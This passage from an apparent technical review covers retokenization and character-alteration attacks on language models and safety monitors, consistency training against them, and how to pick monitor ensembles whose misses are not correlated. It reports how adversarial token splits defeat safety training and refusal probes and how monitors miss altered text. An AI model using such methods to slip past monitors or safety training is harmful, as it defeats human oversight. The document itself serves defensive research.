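| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
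| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some tasks even became easier. When Llama-3.1-8B received long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the right, its accuracy at addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Base models, which only continue text, did much worse at writing a reply, producing strings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues think that both kinds of model treat retokenized text as misspelled, and that base models then imitate the misspelling. A classifier doesn't continue the text, so this failure may matter less for a monitor than for a chatbot.

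The tolerance is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its normal performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%, and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Llama's loss was about twice what Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model in English, though the tasks were different. Losses were largest in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

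A model can also understand a retokenized text and still respond to it differently. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) tracked OLMo-2-7B through training and found that its internal states for different splits of a prompt became more similar in most layers but never identical. With some splits, the model solved programming problems that it failed with the canonical tokenization, but retokenization could hurt its performance on easy problems.

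The differences extend to safety. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) gave OLMo-2-7B 200 harmful requests. None produced an unsafe answer in canonical form, but 22.8% of attempts did when the same requests were heavily split at random. The rate was 40.0% when the splits were chosen to defeat the model's safety training.

### Who can choose the tokens

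This attack requires control over the token numbers. Someone who only types text can't choose how it is split, because the tokenizer always produces the canonical sequence. The risk is limited to models that people run on their own computers and services that accept token numbers directly.

A monitor that receives text and applies its own tokenizer gets the canonical tokenization, whatever tokens the monitored model received. A monitor that reuses the monitored model's token IDs loses this protection, so its software should convert the IDs back to text and retokenize it. Retokenizing doesn't help a probe that reads the monitored model's activations, because the model has already processed the unusual tokens.

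Unfamiliar splits can also occur without an attacker. Ghosh and Jyothi mention developers who prune or replace a tokenizer's vocabulary after training the model. A monitor that checks output in chunks may receive a word cut in two.

For most monitors, though, the best reason to train on retokenized text is that it might help them handle text with altered characters. Altering characters also breaks words into unfamiliar pieces, and anyone who can type can do it.

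### How early layers reassemble words

Each layer of a language model updates every token's internal state, which is a list of numbers. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama2-7B normally receives as single tokens and split them at random into two to five pieces. After each layer, they checked whether the last piece's internal state was closer to the original word's embedding than to any other embedding in the vocabulary. This was true after at least one layer for 93.2% of the words, compared with 66% when they introduced a typo instead.

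Ordinary words that the tokenizer always splits were harder to test because they have no embedding of their own. Kaplan and colleagues inserted the model's hidden state at the word's last piece into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. The model never succeeded for 22.6% of these words.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in more detail. They paired a split word the model reassembled well with one it reassembled badly, and copied parts of the computation from the first into the second. The words in each pair shared either their first or their last piece. When the first pieces differed, copying the output of attention (the step that moves information between tokens) in the second layer closed 53% of the gap. When the last pieces differed, copying attention closed only 1%, but copying the output of the feed-forward step, which processes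 each token separately, closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to carry information about the earlier piece to the last one, where the feed-forward step combines the two.

The same two steps appeared in twelve models from eight families, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. In a related experiment, Yang, Yang and colleagues blocked attention between the characters of a word in the early layers, and both word recovery and task performance fell substantially (*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, 2026).

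Reassembly can fail even on a split that looks easy. Llama2-7B recovered "advanced" from ad + vanced but not from advance + d, where it predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently because it treated the d as the start of a new word. Busigin and Pinter also trained a simple probe on early-layer states to predict whether reassembly would succeed. It scored 0.97 on natural text, where guessing would score 0.5. A developer could use a similar probe to find words that a monitor fails to reassemble, but nobody has tried this on a monitor, and the probe was developed on English words that have a single token.

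### A few splits do most of the damage

The effect is uneven, which average scores don't show. Wolf and colleagues took 20 sentences and tried all 526 ways of splitting one token into two. For each split, they measured how much harder it became for the base version of OLMo-2-7B to predict a fixed continuation. They expressed this in nats, as the change in the natural logarithm of the probability.

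The median split reduced the log-probability of the continuation by 0.11 nats, which lowers its probability by about 10%. In 39.2% of cases, the split made the continuation more likely. The largest effect was a drop of 4.02 nats, which made the continuation about 56 times less likely. It came from splitting "river" into riv + er in a sentence about a canyon. Among the splits that made the continuation less likely, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total reduction.

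Wolf and colleagues could hardly predict which splits would matter. The sentence alone explained 17.9% of the variation, and adding seven properties of the split, including the word's frequency and the position of the cut, raised this only to 21.0%. A tester should therefore try many retokenizations of each item, because two or three random ones could easily miss the split that changes the verdict. The tester should also report the monitor's worst result as well as its average.

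### The refusal signal weakens more than the topic

To learn what changes inside the model when its safety training fails, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on OLMo-2-7B's internal state at the end of canonical prompts. The first, which they call a refusal probe, separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The second sorted harmful requests into six topics, such as fraud or weapons. They then applied both probes, unchanged, to 63 other harmful requests.

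| Tokenization of the request | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many extra tokens as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen to defeat safety training | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would have been right 35% of the time, so a good deal of topic information survived. Splitting the text damaged both signals, but the attack further damaged only the refusal signal.

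The refusal probe is the closest thing to a monitor in this study, and its miss rate rose from zero to 68%. Switching to a probe for dangerous topics wouldn't solve the problem. In an earlier run of the experiment, an attack aimed at the topic probe made it fail on 36 of the 49 requests it had classified correctly.

Wolf and colleagues also artificially strengthened the refusal signal on 80 attacked requests that had produced unsafe answers. The model then refused 78.7% of them, so it was still able to refuse, and the attacked requests had only failed to trigger refusal. The intervention isn't usable as a defense, because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

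### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to treat retokenized text as it already treats canonical text. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference and trains a second copy, the student. The reference receives the canonical prompt, and the student receives retokenized versions of it. The loss measures how far the student departs from the reference in next-token probabilities or internal states. This requires no labels because the model's behavior on canonical text is the target.

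Wolf and colleagues drew eight random retokenizations of each prompt, which averaged 3.62 times as many tokens as the original. The student trained on the two retokenizations with the largest loss and on the canonical version. Including the canonical version roughly preserved the student's ordinary behavior. Of the 5,600 training prompts, 1,547 were harmful requests and the rest were harmless instructions.

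Only the prompt is retokenized in this method, and there is a mathematical reason for leaving the target alone. Let X be the text that the model should predict, and let q(t | X) be the probability that the training software chooses token sequence t for it. If the software retokenizes this target, then for any model P:

expected loss ≥ E[−log P(X)] + E[H(q(· | X))]

The first term is the loss from predicting the text. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, in the software's choice of split, which training cannot remove. If the software picks among eight splits of a word with equal probability, the word adds log 8, or about 2.08 nats, to the loss. The best possible model would also learn to reproduce the random splits in its own output.

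Now let Z be the text of the prompt and t a random retokenization of it, while the target keeps its canonical tokens. Once Z is known, t reveals nothing more about what comes next:

P(X | Z, t) = P(X | Z)

lowest possible loss = H(X | Z)

This is the same minimum as in ordinary training, so changing a perfect model's predictions would not lower its loss. The result applies only to that ideal minimum, and a short training run can still damage a real model.

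A monitor fits the favorable case well because the message to be judged is the prompt and the verdict is the target. So a developer can retokenize the message as heavily as needed and leave the verdict unchanged.

### Results and side effects

The table shows how different kinds of training affected OLMo-2-7B. Attack success is the share of 200 new harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer when an attacker chose the splits. The next column shows refusals of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The last three columns show percentage-point changes on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval).

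| Training | Attack success | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | – | – | – |
| Consistency, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| Light random splits in prompt and answer | 20.5% | 10.8% | −9.4 | −17.3 | −17.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
| Consistency, matching outputs | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
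| Consistency, matching internal states | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts stopped the attack as well as consistency training but did more damage elsewhere. Its refusal rate is unstable, since two further training runs gave 9.2% and 11.0%. The absolute attack rates also depend on Llama Guard, which judged the answers. A hand check of 56 answers it had labeled unsafe found that only 39 complied with a harmful request. A second automatic judge gave lower rates throughout, but the trained models still did far better than the untrained one.

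The side effects were worse in smaller models, which is a concern because monitors are often small. Matching internal states at the end of the prompt lowered Gemma-3-4B's score on the mathematical problems by 54.1 points and Llama-3.2-3B's score on general knowledge by 29.3 points. A monitor may not need mathematics, but such large losses suggest that the training changed much more than the model's tolerance of odd splits. With output matching, Llama-3.2-3B also refused 19% of safe prompts instead of 6%, which in a monitor would be equivalent to about three times as many false alarms.

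The training data mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. When Wolf and colleagues trained on only harmless prompts, attack success fell only from 40.0% to 31.5%. This training removed about three quarters of the distance between the final internal states of canonical and retokenized harmful requests, but the refusal probe caught only 33.3% of attacked requests, compared with 92.1% after training on a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts. The remaining distance evidently included the part that matters for safety. After training on only harmful prompts, the model refused 46.5% of harmless instructions. A developer training a monitor this way should use plenty of both harmless and harmful prompts.

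Light splitting was not enough either: output matching left attack success at 16.5% when the text was split into 1.28 times as many tokens instead of 3.62 times. Extra retokenizations couldn't replace distinct prompts. When Wolf and colleagues cut the number of distinct prompts to an eighth on Llama-3.2-3B and made up the difference with extra retokenizations, attack success rose from 2.2% to 20.6%. With the same reduced set of prompts and no extra retokenizations, it was only 6.0%. Matching internal states both at the end of the prompt and along the answer avoided this problem, keeping attack success between 1.3% and 2.6% in every version.

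The most useful result for a text monitor involves misspellings, which anybody can type. Random character substitutions raised OLMo-2-7B's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5%. Consistency training on the mixture reduced the rate to 1% or less, even though the training included no misspellings. Training on harmless prompts alone raised it from 19.5% to 26.5%.

The training didn't always protect against other attacks. One such attack uses an automatic search to find strings to append to a request. Output matching lowered this attack's success rate on Llama-3.2-3B but raised it from 65.5% to 81.6% on OLMo-2-7B and from 46.5% to 73.5% on Gemma-3-4B. Matching internal states at the end of the prompt lowered the success rate on all three models. A defender who trains a monitor against one kind of manipulation has to test it against the others too.

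### Training with random splits

Consistency training grew out of an older and simpler idea, varying the splits during ordinary training. BPE-dropout, introduced in 2020 and first used in machine translation, skips some of the tokenizer's merges at random, so the model receives the same word split in different ways. In 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested it at inference to break up attack strings that depend on exact tokens. Using it only at inference requires no training, but Zheng and colleagues found that a model never trained on such splits loses accuracy on ordinary text.

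Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, examined how the random splits should be drawn. With BPE-dropout, the number of splits is hard to control. At a dropout rate of 50%, one sentence received anywhere from 6 to 44 extra splits. A newer method, StochasTok, repeatedly picks a token and replaces it with two smaller ones. The developer can control the number of splits, but the method produces some token sequences more often than others and can't produce some at all. For example, it can't turn "revolution" into re + vol + ution if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because it would need one of them as an intermediate step. Steger and colleagues therefore sampled uniformly from all token sequences with a given number of splits.

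Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most b's. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of questions correctly when they were tokenized canonically. Accuracy fell by 29.8 points when tokens were split randomly, and to 6.1% when an attacker chose the splits. Fine-tuning with StochasTok, using half as many splits as tokens, reduced the loss from random splits to 0.5 points. Fine-tuning on uniformly sampled tokenizations did about as well on random splits and kept accuracy at 69.6% under attack. Neither method lowered accuracy on canonically tokenized questions by much, and some versions improved it.

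Random splits did hurt performance when Steger and colleagues used them from the start of training, where the model has to predict the retokenized text. In a model with 50 million parameters, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 29.8 to 53.1, as expected from the entropy term in Wolf and colleagues' inequality. The model's overall accuracy on Altıntaş and colleagues' test of altered questions fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. It did better on typing errors from neighboring keys and worse on abbreviations, but these categories are small and the model scored close to chance on many of them.

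A developer who can't retrain a monitor may still get some benefit from retokenizing the worked examples in its prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 18.8% of attacked spelling questions correctly when given five canonically tokenized examples, and 45% to 51% when the examples were retokenized. But on ordinary benchmarks with random splits, the improvement was usually a few points or less.

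### Byte-level models as an alternative

A model whose only tokens are single bytes has one token sequence for each text, so nobody can retokenize its input. Misspellings also change less of the sequence, because changing one letter doesn't affect the tokens for the letters around it. Tao and colleagues found that the character-level model CANINE handled random character changes better than three subword models did.

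The advantage doesn't extend to every alteration. A look-alike letter is still encoded as different bytes. On Altıntaş and colleagues' test, ByT5 had the same average drop as the best-normalized subword model and failed on styled text. Byte sequences are also long. ByT5 produced 3.8 times as many tokens per word as mBERT, so comparing every pair of tokens in attention takes about 14 times as much computation.

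Feeding single characters to an existing subword model is an easy way to imitate a character-level model. It also gives each text only one possible token sequence, but the model still has to reassemble every word. Ghosh and Jyothi found that single-character input lowered performance across their 27 languages by 16.1% for Qwen3-8B and 41.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Byte-level monitors are immune to retokenization, but this adds little when the defender's monitor tokenizes the text itself, and normalization does more against look-alike and styled letters. The main benefit of a byte-level monitor is therefore better handling of misspellings, and consistency training may provide some of that without the longer sequences. A byte-level monitor could still be useful in an ensemble if it makes different mistakes from the other monitors.

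### From chat models to monitors

Nearly all these experiments tested chat models or models answering multiple-choice questions. Wolf and colleagues used Llama Guard only as a judge and didn't retokenize its input. The closest precedent is a 2021 method by Wang, Ruder and Neubig, which Wolf and colleagues describe. It fine-tuned multilingual classifiers on correct labels and penalized them for making different predictions on the canonical and randomly split versions of a text.

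A developer could train a monitor with the same combination. Let s(t) be the monitor's score for token sequence t, where t₀ is the canonical tokenization of a message and t₁ is a random tokenization of the same message. The developer would add a term such as (s(t₁) − s(t₀))² to the usual training loss on labeled examples. The labels are important because, with the consistency term alone, a monitor that passes a harmful message in canonical form would learn to pass it in every form.

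Retokenized examples are easy to make because the text stays the same, so the correct verdict does too. Altering characters can change a word's meaning, so the reviewers described earlier need to check those examples. It seems sensible to train on many retokenized messages and fewer reviewed, altered ones, then test on altered messages that weren't in the training data. The test should also include harmless messages, given the rise in refusals on Llama-3.2-3B.

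### Whether steadier monitors disagree less

Two monitors that react differently to an altered message can reveal the alteration by disagreeing. If training makes both less sensitive to alterations, they should disagree less often. This drop in disagreement is good if both monitors now catch the message, but dangerous if both now miss it. The table gives an example with 1,000 altered harmful messages.

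| | Missed by each monitor | Missed by both | Missed by only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, independent errors | 200 | 40 | 320 |
| After training, independent errors | 50 | 2 or 3 | 95 |
| After training, identical errors | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the last row, each monitor is four times as good as before, but the pair misses more messages than it did without training. The two monitors also no longer disagree, so disagreement can't serve as a warning. Real monitors would fall between the last two rows.

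No study here has measured whether monitors trained this way come to miss the same messages. Output matching made both OLMo-2-7B and Gemma-3-4B more vulnerable to appended attack strings, even though their tokenizers differ, so monitors trained with the same method might pick up the same new weakness. A defender can check by testing the monitors on the same altered messages before and after training and recording their joint misses. If joint misses rise, it may be better to train the monitors on different data or with different loss functions, or to leave one of them untrained.

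## Choosing monitors that do not miss the same inputs

A second monitor reduces misses only if it flags some of the harmful messages that the first one misses. A different tokenizer is one reason to expect that it will. But a defender can buy only a limited number of monitors, and one with an unusual tokenizer may be less accurate than one with an ordinary tokenizer.

### The joint miss rate of two monitors

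For each harmful message, M₁ is 1 if the first monitor misses the message and 0 if the monitor flags it. M₂ is defined the same way for the second monitor. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both monitors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate J.

If the misses were independent, J would equal p₁p₂. The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is the difference between the two:

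covariance = J − p₁p₂

The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so:

J = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that comes from making the same mistakes. The table shows the calculation for four pairs.

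| Miss rates | ρ | Chance term | Correlation term | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0.36 | 1.00% | 3.24% | 4.2% |
| 10% and 10% | 0.26 | 1.00% | 2.34% | 3.3% |
| 8% and 8% | 0.36 | 0.64% | 2.65% | 3.3% |
| 10% and 30% | 0.10 | 3.00% | 1.37% | 4.4% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate about as much as lowering both monitors' miss rates from 10% to 8%. A weaker partner can be the worse choice even when its mistakes are less correlated. The partner that misses 30% has by far the lowest correlation in the table, yet its pair has the highest joint miss rate. Its correlation would have to fall below about 0.09 for it to be a better choice than the 10% partner with a correlation of 0.36.

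A single better monitor can also outperform a pair. One that misses 4% of harmful messages does slightly better than the pair in the top row and may raise fewer false alarms.

The joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two monitors' miss rates, so when the monitors differ in accuracy, the correlation ρ between their misses can't reach 1. With miss rates of 10% and 30%, the maximum is 0.51, which occurs when the weaker monitor misses everything that the stronger one misses. At a correlation of 0.5, close to that maximum, the weaker monitor would catch almost none of the inputs that the stronger one misses.

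### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The expected benefit depends on the teams making independent mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

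Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of the tests, the chance of eight independent failures coinciding on at least one of the million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000.

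Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Having programmers work separately doesn't prevent these shared mistakes, and training two monitors separately wouldn't either if some harmful messages are hard for any model to recognize.

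Redundancy can help even when programs share failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students, using 23 models and three programming languages. On average, groups of three programs that voted were more reliable than single programs.

### Language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

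Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 on the second. On the first set, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy also raised agreement by about 5.5 points. A defender who chooses the most accurate monitors may therefore be choosing the ones most likely to share mistakes.

Their measure doesn't carry over directly to monitors. If a monitor can only flag or pass a message, two monitors that both miss it have given the same wrong verdict, so their agreement when both are wrong is always 100%. A measure for monitors has to count how often both are wrong.

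Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define a measure that does this, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement on an item, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each possible answer and adds up the products. The result is the chance that they would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Averaging over all items gives the observed figure. The expected figure is the agreement of two independent models that are equally accurate. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and each item has n possible answers, then:

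expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂) / (n−1)

A κ of 1 means the models agree completely, 0 means they agree only as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

For two monitors that give only verdicts, n is 2. The pair in the top row of the table agrees on 88.5% of harmful messages, because both are right on 84.2% and wrong on 4.2%. Independent monitors would agree on 82%, so κ is (0.885 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.36, the same as ρ. κ and ρ are always equal when the monitors have equal miss rates, and they are close for the pair with miss rates of 10% and 30%, at 0.08 and 0.10. CAPA is more useful when monitors return probabilities, since it counts scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as half an agreement instead of a complete disagreement. But as with ρ, calculating the rate of joint misses from CAPA also requires the monitors' miss rates.

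Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse.

They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. A monitor that checks another model's output might show the same bias, which is a reason to measure its misses on output from the model it will monitor.

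### How many monitors a panel is worth

With more than two models, the average correlation gives a rough idea of how much independent information a panel contains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average error correlation between pairs:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

In Kohli's panel, nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. If the correlation stayed the same, adding judges could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

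The panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the easy items, where at least 80% of 100 human annotators agreed. Ambiguity therefore doesn't explain the result, although people disagreed about many of the items and some "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairs of judges from the same company had a correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

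Effective votes measure the extent to which averaging reduces random error. They don't give the chance that every monitor misses a message, so they are better for spotting a redundant panel than for estimating how much protection it provides.

### Different families, similar shared error

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ran the study closest to a test of paired monitors, reported in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models from five families the same true and false claims from five datasets, and measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. This is analogous to two monitors missing the same harmful message. They read each model's verdict from its text output and also from probes on its internal activity, which they fitted using two methods.

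The table of four pairs includes this study's average correlations, which are 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families.

| Probe method | Pairing | Error correlation | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Difference of averages | different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic regression | different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

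Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both methods, but shared error fell by less than a point with one and rose by half a point with the other. This is partly because two families had only one model each, and those models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in cross-family pairs. Gorbett and colleagues made the comparison fairer by leaving them out, but the benefit was still only 0.9 points with one method and zero with the other. There was no benefit when they compared only models of similar size.

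Shared error varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A defender who picks a second monitor because it comes from another company therefore ignores most of what distinguishes a good pair from a bad one.

Accuracy made a larger difference. Replacing text outputs with the simpler probes cut shared error from 13.3% to 9.1%. Most of this drop came from the chance term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) similarly found that skill mattered more than model lineage in panels of monitors.

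These results also give little reason to expect much from a new tokenizer on ordinary text. The five families in the Gorbett study (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J) don't all use the same tokenizer, so most cross-family pairs differed in tokenizer as well as in training data and design. Together, these differences lowered shared error by at most a point. The tokenizer alone could have lowered it more only if the other differences raised it.

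### Combining the verdicts

A defender can combine monitors using one of three common rules, flagging a message if any monitor flags it, if most do, or if their average score is above a threshold. The table compares the first two rules for three monitors that each miss 10% of harmful messages and flag 2% of harmless ones. The correlated columns assume that the monitors share a single verdict on a random 36% of messages and judge the rest independently, so the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.36.

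| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Correlation shrinks the reduction in misses from a hundredfold to less than threefold. The any-flag rule still misses the fewest messages, but on a service with a million harmless messages a day it would raise about 45,000 false alarms instead of 20,000. The majority rule reduces both misses and false alarms.

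A fair comparison gives each rule the same false alarm rate. To keep an any-flag ensemble of three independent monitors at 2%, the defender would have to raise each monitor's threshold until it flagged only about 0.67% of harmless messages, which would make each monitor miss more harmful ones. Monitors in a majority ensemble could use lower thresholds, so each would miss fewer. Which rule misses fewer harmful messages overall depends on how the monitors' scores are distributed, so the defender has to test both.

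How well averaging works can't be calculated from the monitors' error rates either. Averaging keeps information that a vote discards, because a score just below the threshold still counts toward the average. But the scores need a common scale. If one monitor rarely scores anything above 0.6 and another often gives 0.9, the second will dominate the average. One remedy is to replace each score with the share of harmless test messages that the same monitor scored lower.

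A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. The vote still beat the models' average score of about 75%. A majority vote is reasonable for someone who can't tell which model is best, but a defender with a labeled test set can usually identify it.

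At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore does not by itself show, as Manrique and colleagues conclude, that the models' combined knowledge covered nearly every question and that voting failed to extract it. Judging an any-flag ensemble only by its misses is misleading for the same reason. Fifteen monitors that each flagged a random 10% of messages would together flag 79% of harmful messages, but also 79% of harmless ones.

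More elaborate voting recovers little of the accuracy lost when judges make the same errors. On one dataset, Kohli found that the nine judges together were 72.0% accurate, while independent judges of the same quality should have reached 94.0%. Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy raised the result to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the best reliable method closed at most 11% of the gap. Removing a judge often helped more, and dropping one highly correlated model raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

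### Errors of judgment and errors caused by characters

The shared-error studies used clean text, so they mostly measured errors of judgment. A monitor makes such an error when it receives every word normally but doesn't recognize that the message is harmful, perhaps because the request is indirect or the monitor's training labels were inconsistent. If two tokenizers both encode "doctor" as a single token, their models receive the same word, so there is little reason to expect the difference in tokenizers to change how they classify the message.

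Unusual characters cause a different kind of error, in which a monitor misses a message it would otherwise have flagged because it loses or misreads an important word. Tokenizer differences could matter here, because one monitor may receive the word intact while another receives fragments.

Under the formula, error correlation also has a larger effect on the joint miss rate in this case. When two monitors each miss 10% of clean messages, lowering ρ by 0.1 lowers the joint miss rate by 0.9 percentage points. When each misses 50% of altered messages, the same change lowers it by 2.5 percentage points.

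A single correlation figure for all traffic could hide the benefit of using a different tokenizer. For example, a test set might have 950 clean harmful messages and 50 altered ones, and the different tokenizer might make the monitors' misses less correlated only on the altered ones.

| | Same tokenizer | Different tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: each misses 10%, ρ = 0.36 in both pairs | 4.2% missed by both | 4.2% missed by both |
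| Altered: each misses 50%, ρ = 0.8 or 0.2 | 45% missed by both | 30% missed by both |
| All 1,000 messages | 6.3% missed by both | 5.5% missed by both |

The overall improvement is less than a point, but the pair's joint misses on altered text fall by a third, which is the relevant figure when someone alters every message. These numbers are invented, and the real size of the effect is unknown.

The results described earlier are mixed on whether models that share a tokenizer fail on the same inputs. In Tao and colleagues' test, embedding models with the same tokenizer reacted more similarly to random character changes. But thirteen of the fourteen models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained did badly on the same styled text. In Shill and Nandi's experiments, two versions of a detector shared a tokenizer but reacted to look-alike letters in opposite directions.

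The combination rule affects how much tokenizer variety can help. If an alteration breaks a word for two monitors out of three, a majority vote passes the message even though the third monitor flagged it. With scores of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.95, the average is 0.38, which also falls below a threshold of 0.5. Only the any-flag rule is sure to act on the flag from the one monitor that received the word intact. A defender who wants variety mainly for protection against unusual characters should therefore not use a majority vote.

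### The nearest existing test

*Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2019), an early study of toxic comments, comes closest to testing a mixed ensemble on altered text. The ensemble averaged the probabilities from a classifier based on BERT, which splits words with WordPiece, and a model that builds its representation of each word from characters and was trained to recover words from altered spellings. The test comments contained altered toxic words and harmless filler.

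The character-based model caught more toxic comments than BERT when the comments had only altered characters (64.2% versus 60.8%). BERT caught more when they had only added filler (88.2% versus 81.0%). The table shows results on Wikipedia comments with both changes. The ranking score is the chance that a random toxic comment scores above a random harmless one.

| Training | Model | Toxic comments caught | Ranking score |
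|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | BERT | 60.4% | 0.901 |
| Clean text | Character-based | 59.7% | 0.918 |
| Clean text | Average of both | 72.5% | 0.921 |
| Altered text | BERT | 76.5% | 0.940 |
| Altered text | Character-based | 73.3% | 0.932 |
| Altered text | Average of both | 79.9% | 0.942 |

With clean training, the ensemble seems to catch about 12 percentage points more of the comments it should flag than either model alone, but most of that gain probably came from flagging more comments overall. The published scores imply that about 59% of BERT's flags were correct, compared with about 50% of the ensemble's. The ensemble's ranking score, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was only 0.003 higher than the better model's. After training on altered text, the ensemble's 3.4-point gain over BERT looks more like a real improvement, because the share of flags that were correct stayed at about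 51% to 52%.

The ensemble did better on a second collection, of tweets. After training on clean text, its ranking score was 0.774, compared with 0.747 for the better single model. After training on altered text, the scores were 0.827 and 0.769. These figures are less precise, though, because the test set had only 860 tweets.

Kurita and colleagues give some evidence that a character-based model and a subword model can complement each other. They don't show that the tokenizer was responsible, because the two models also differed in architecture, size and training data, and only one was trained to repair words.

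### An experiment that varies only the tokenizer

No published ensemble study seems to have varied only the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models that are identical except for their tokenizers, so such a study is possible.

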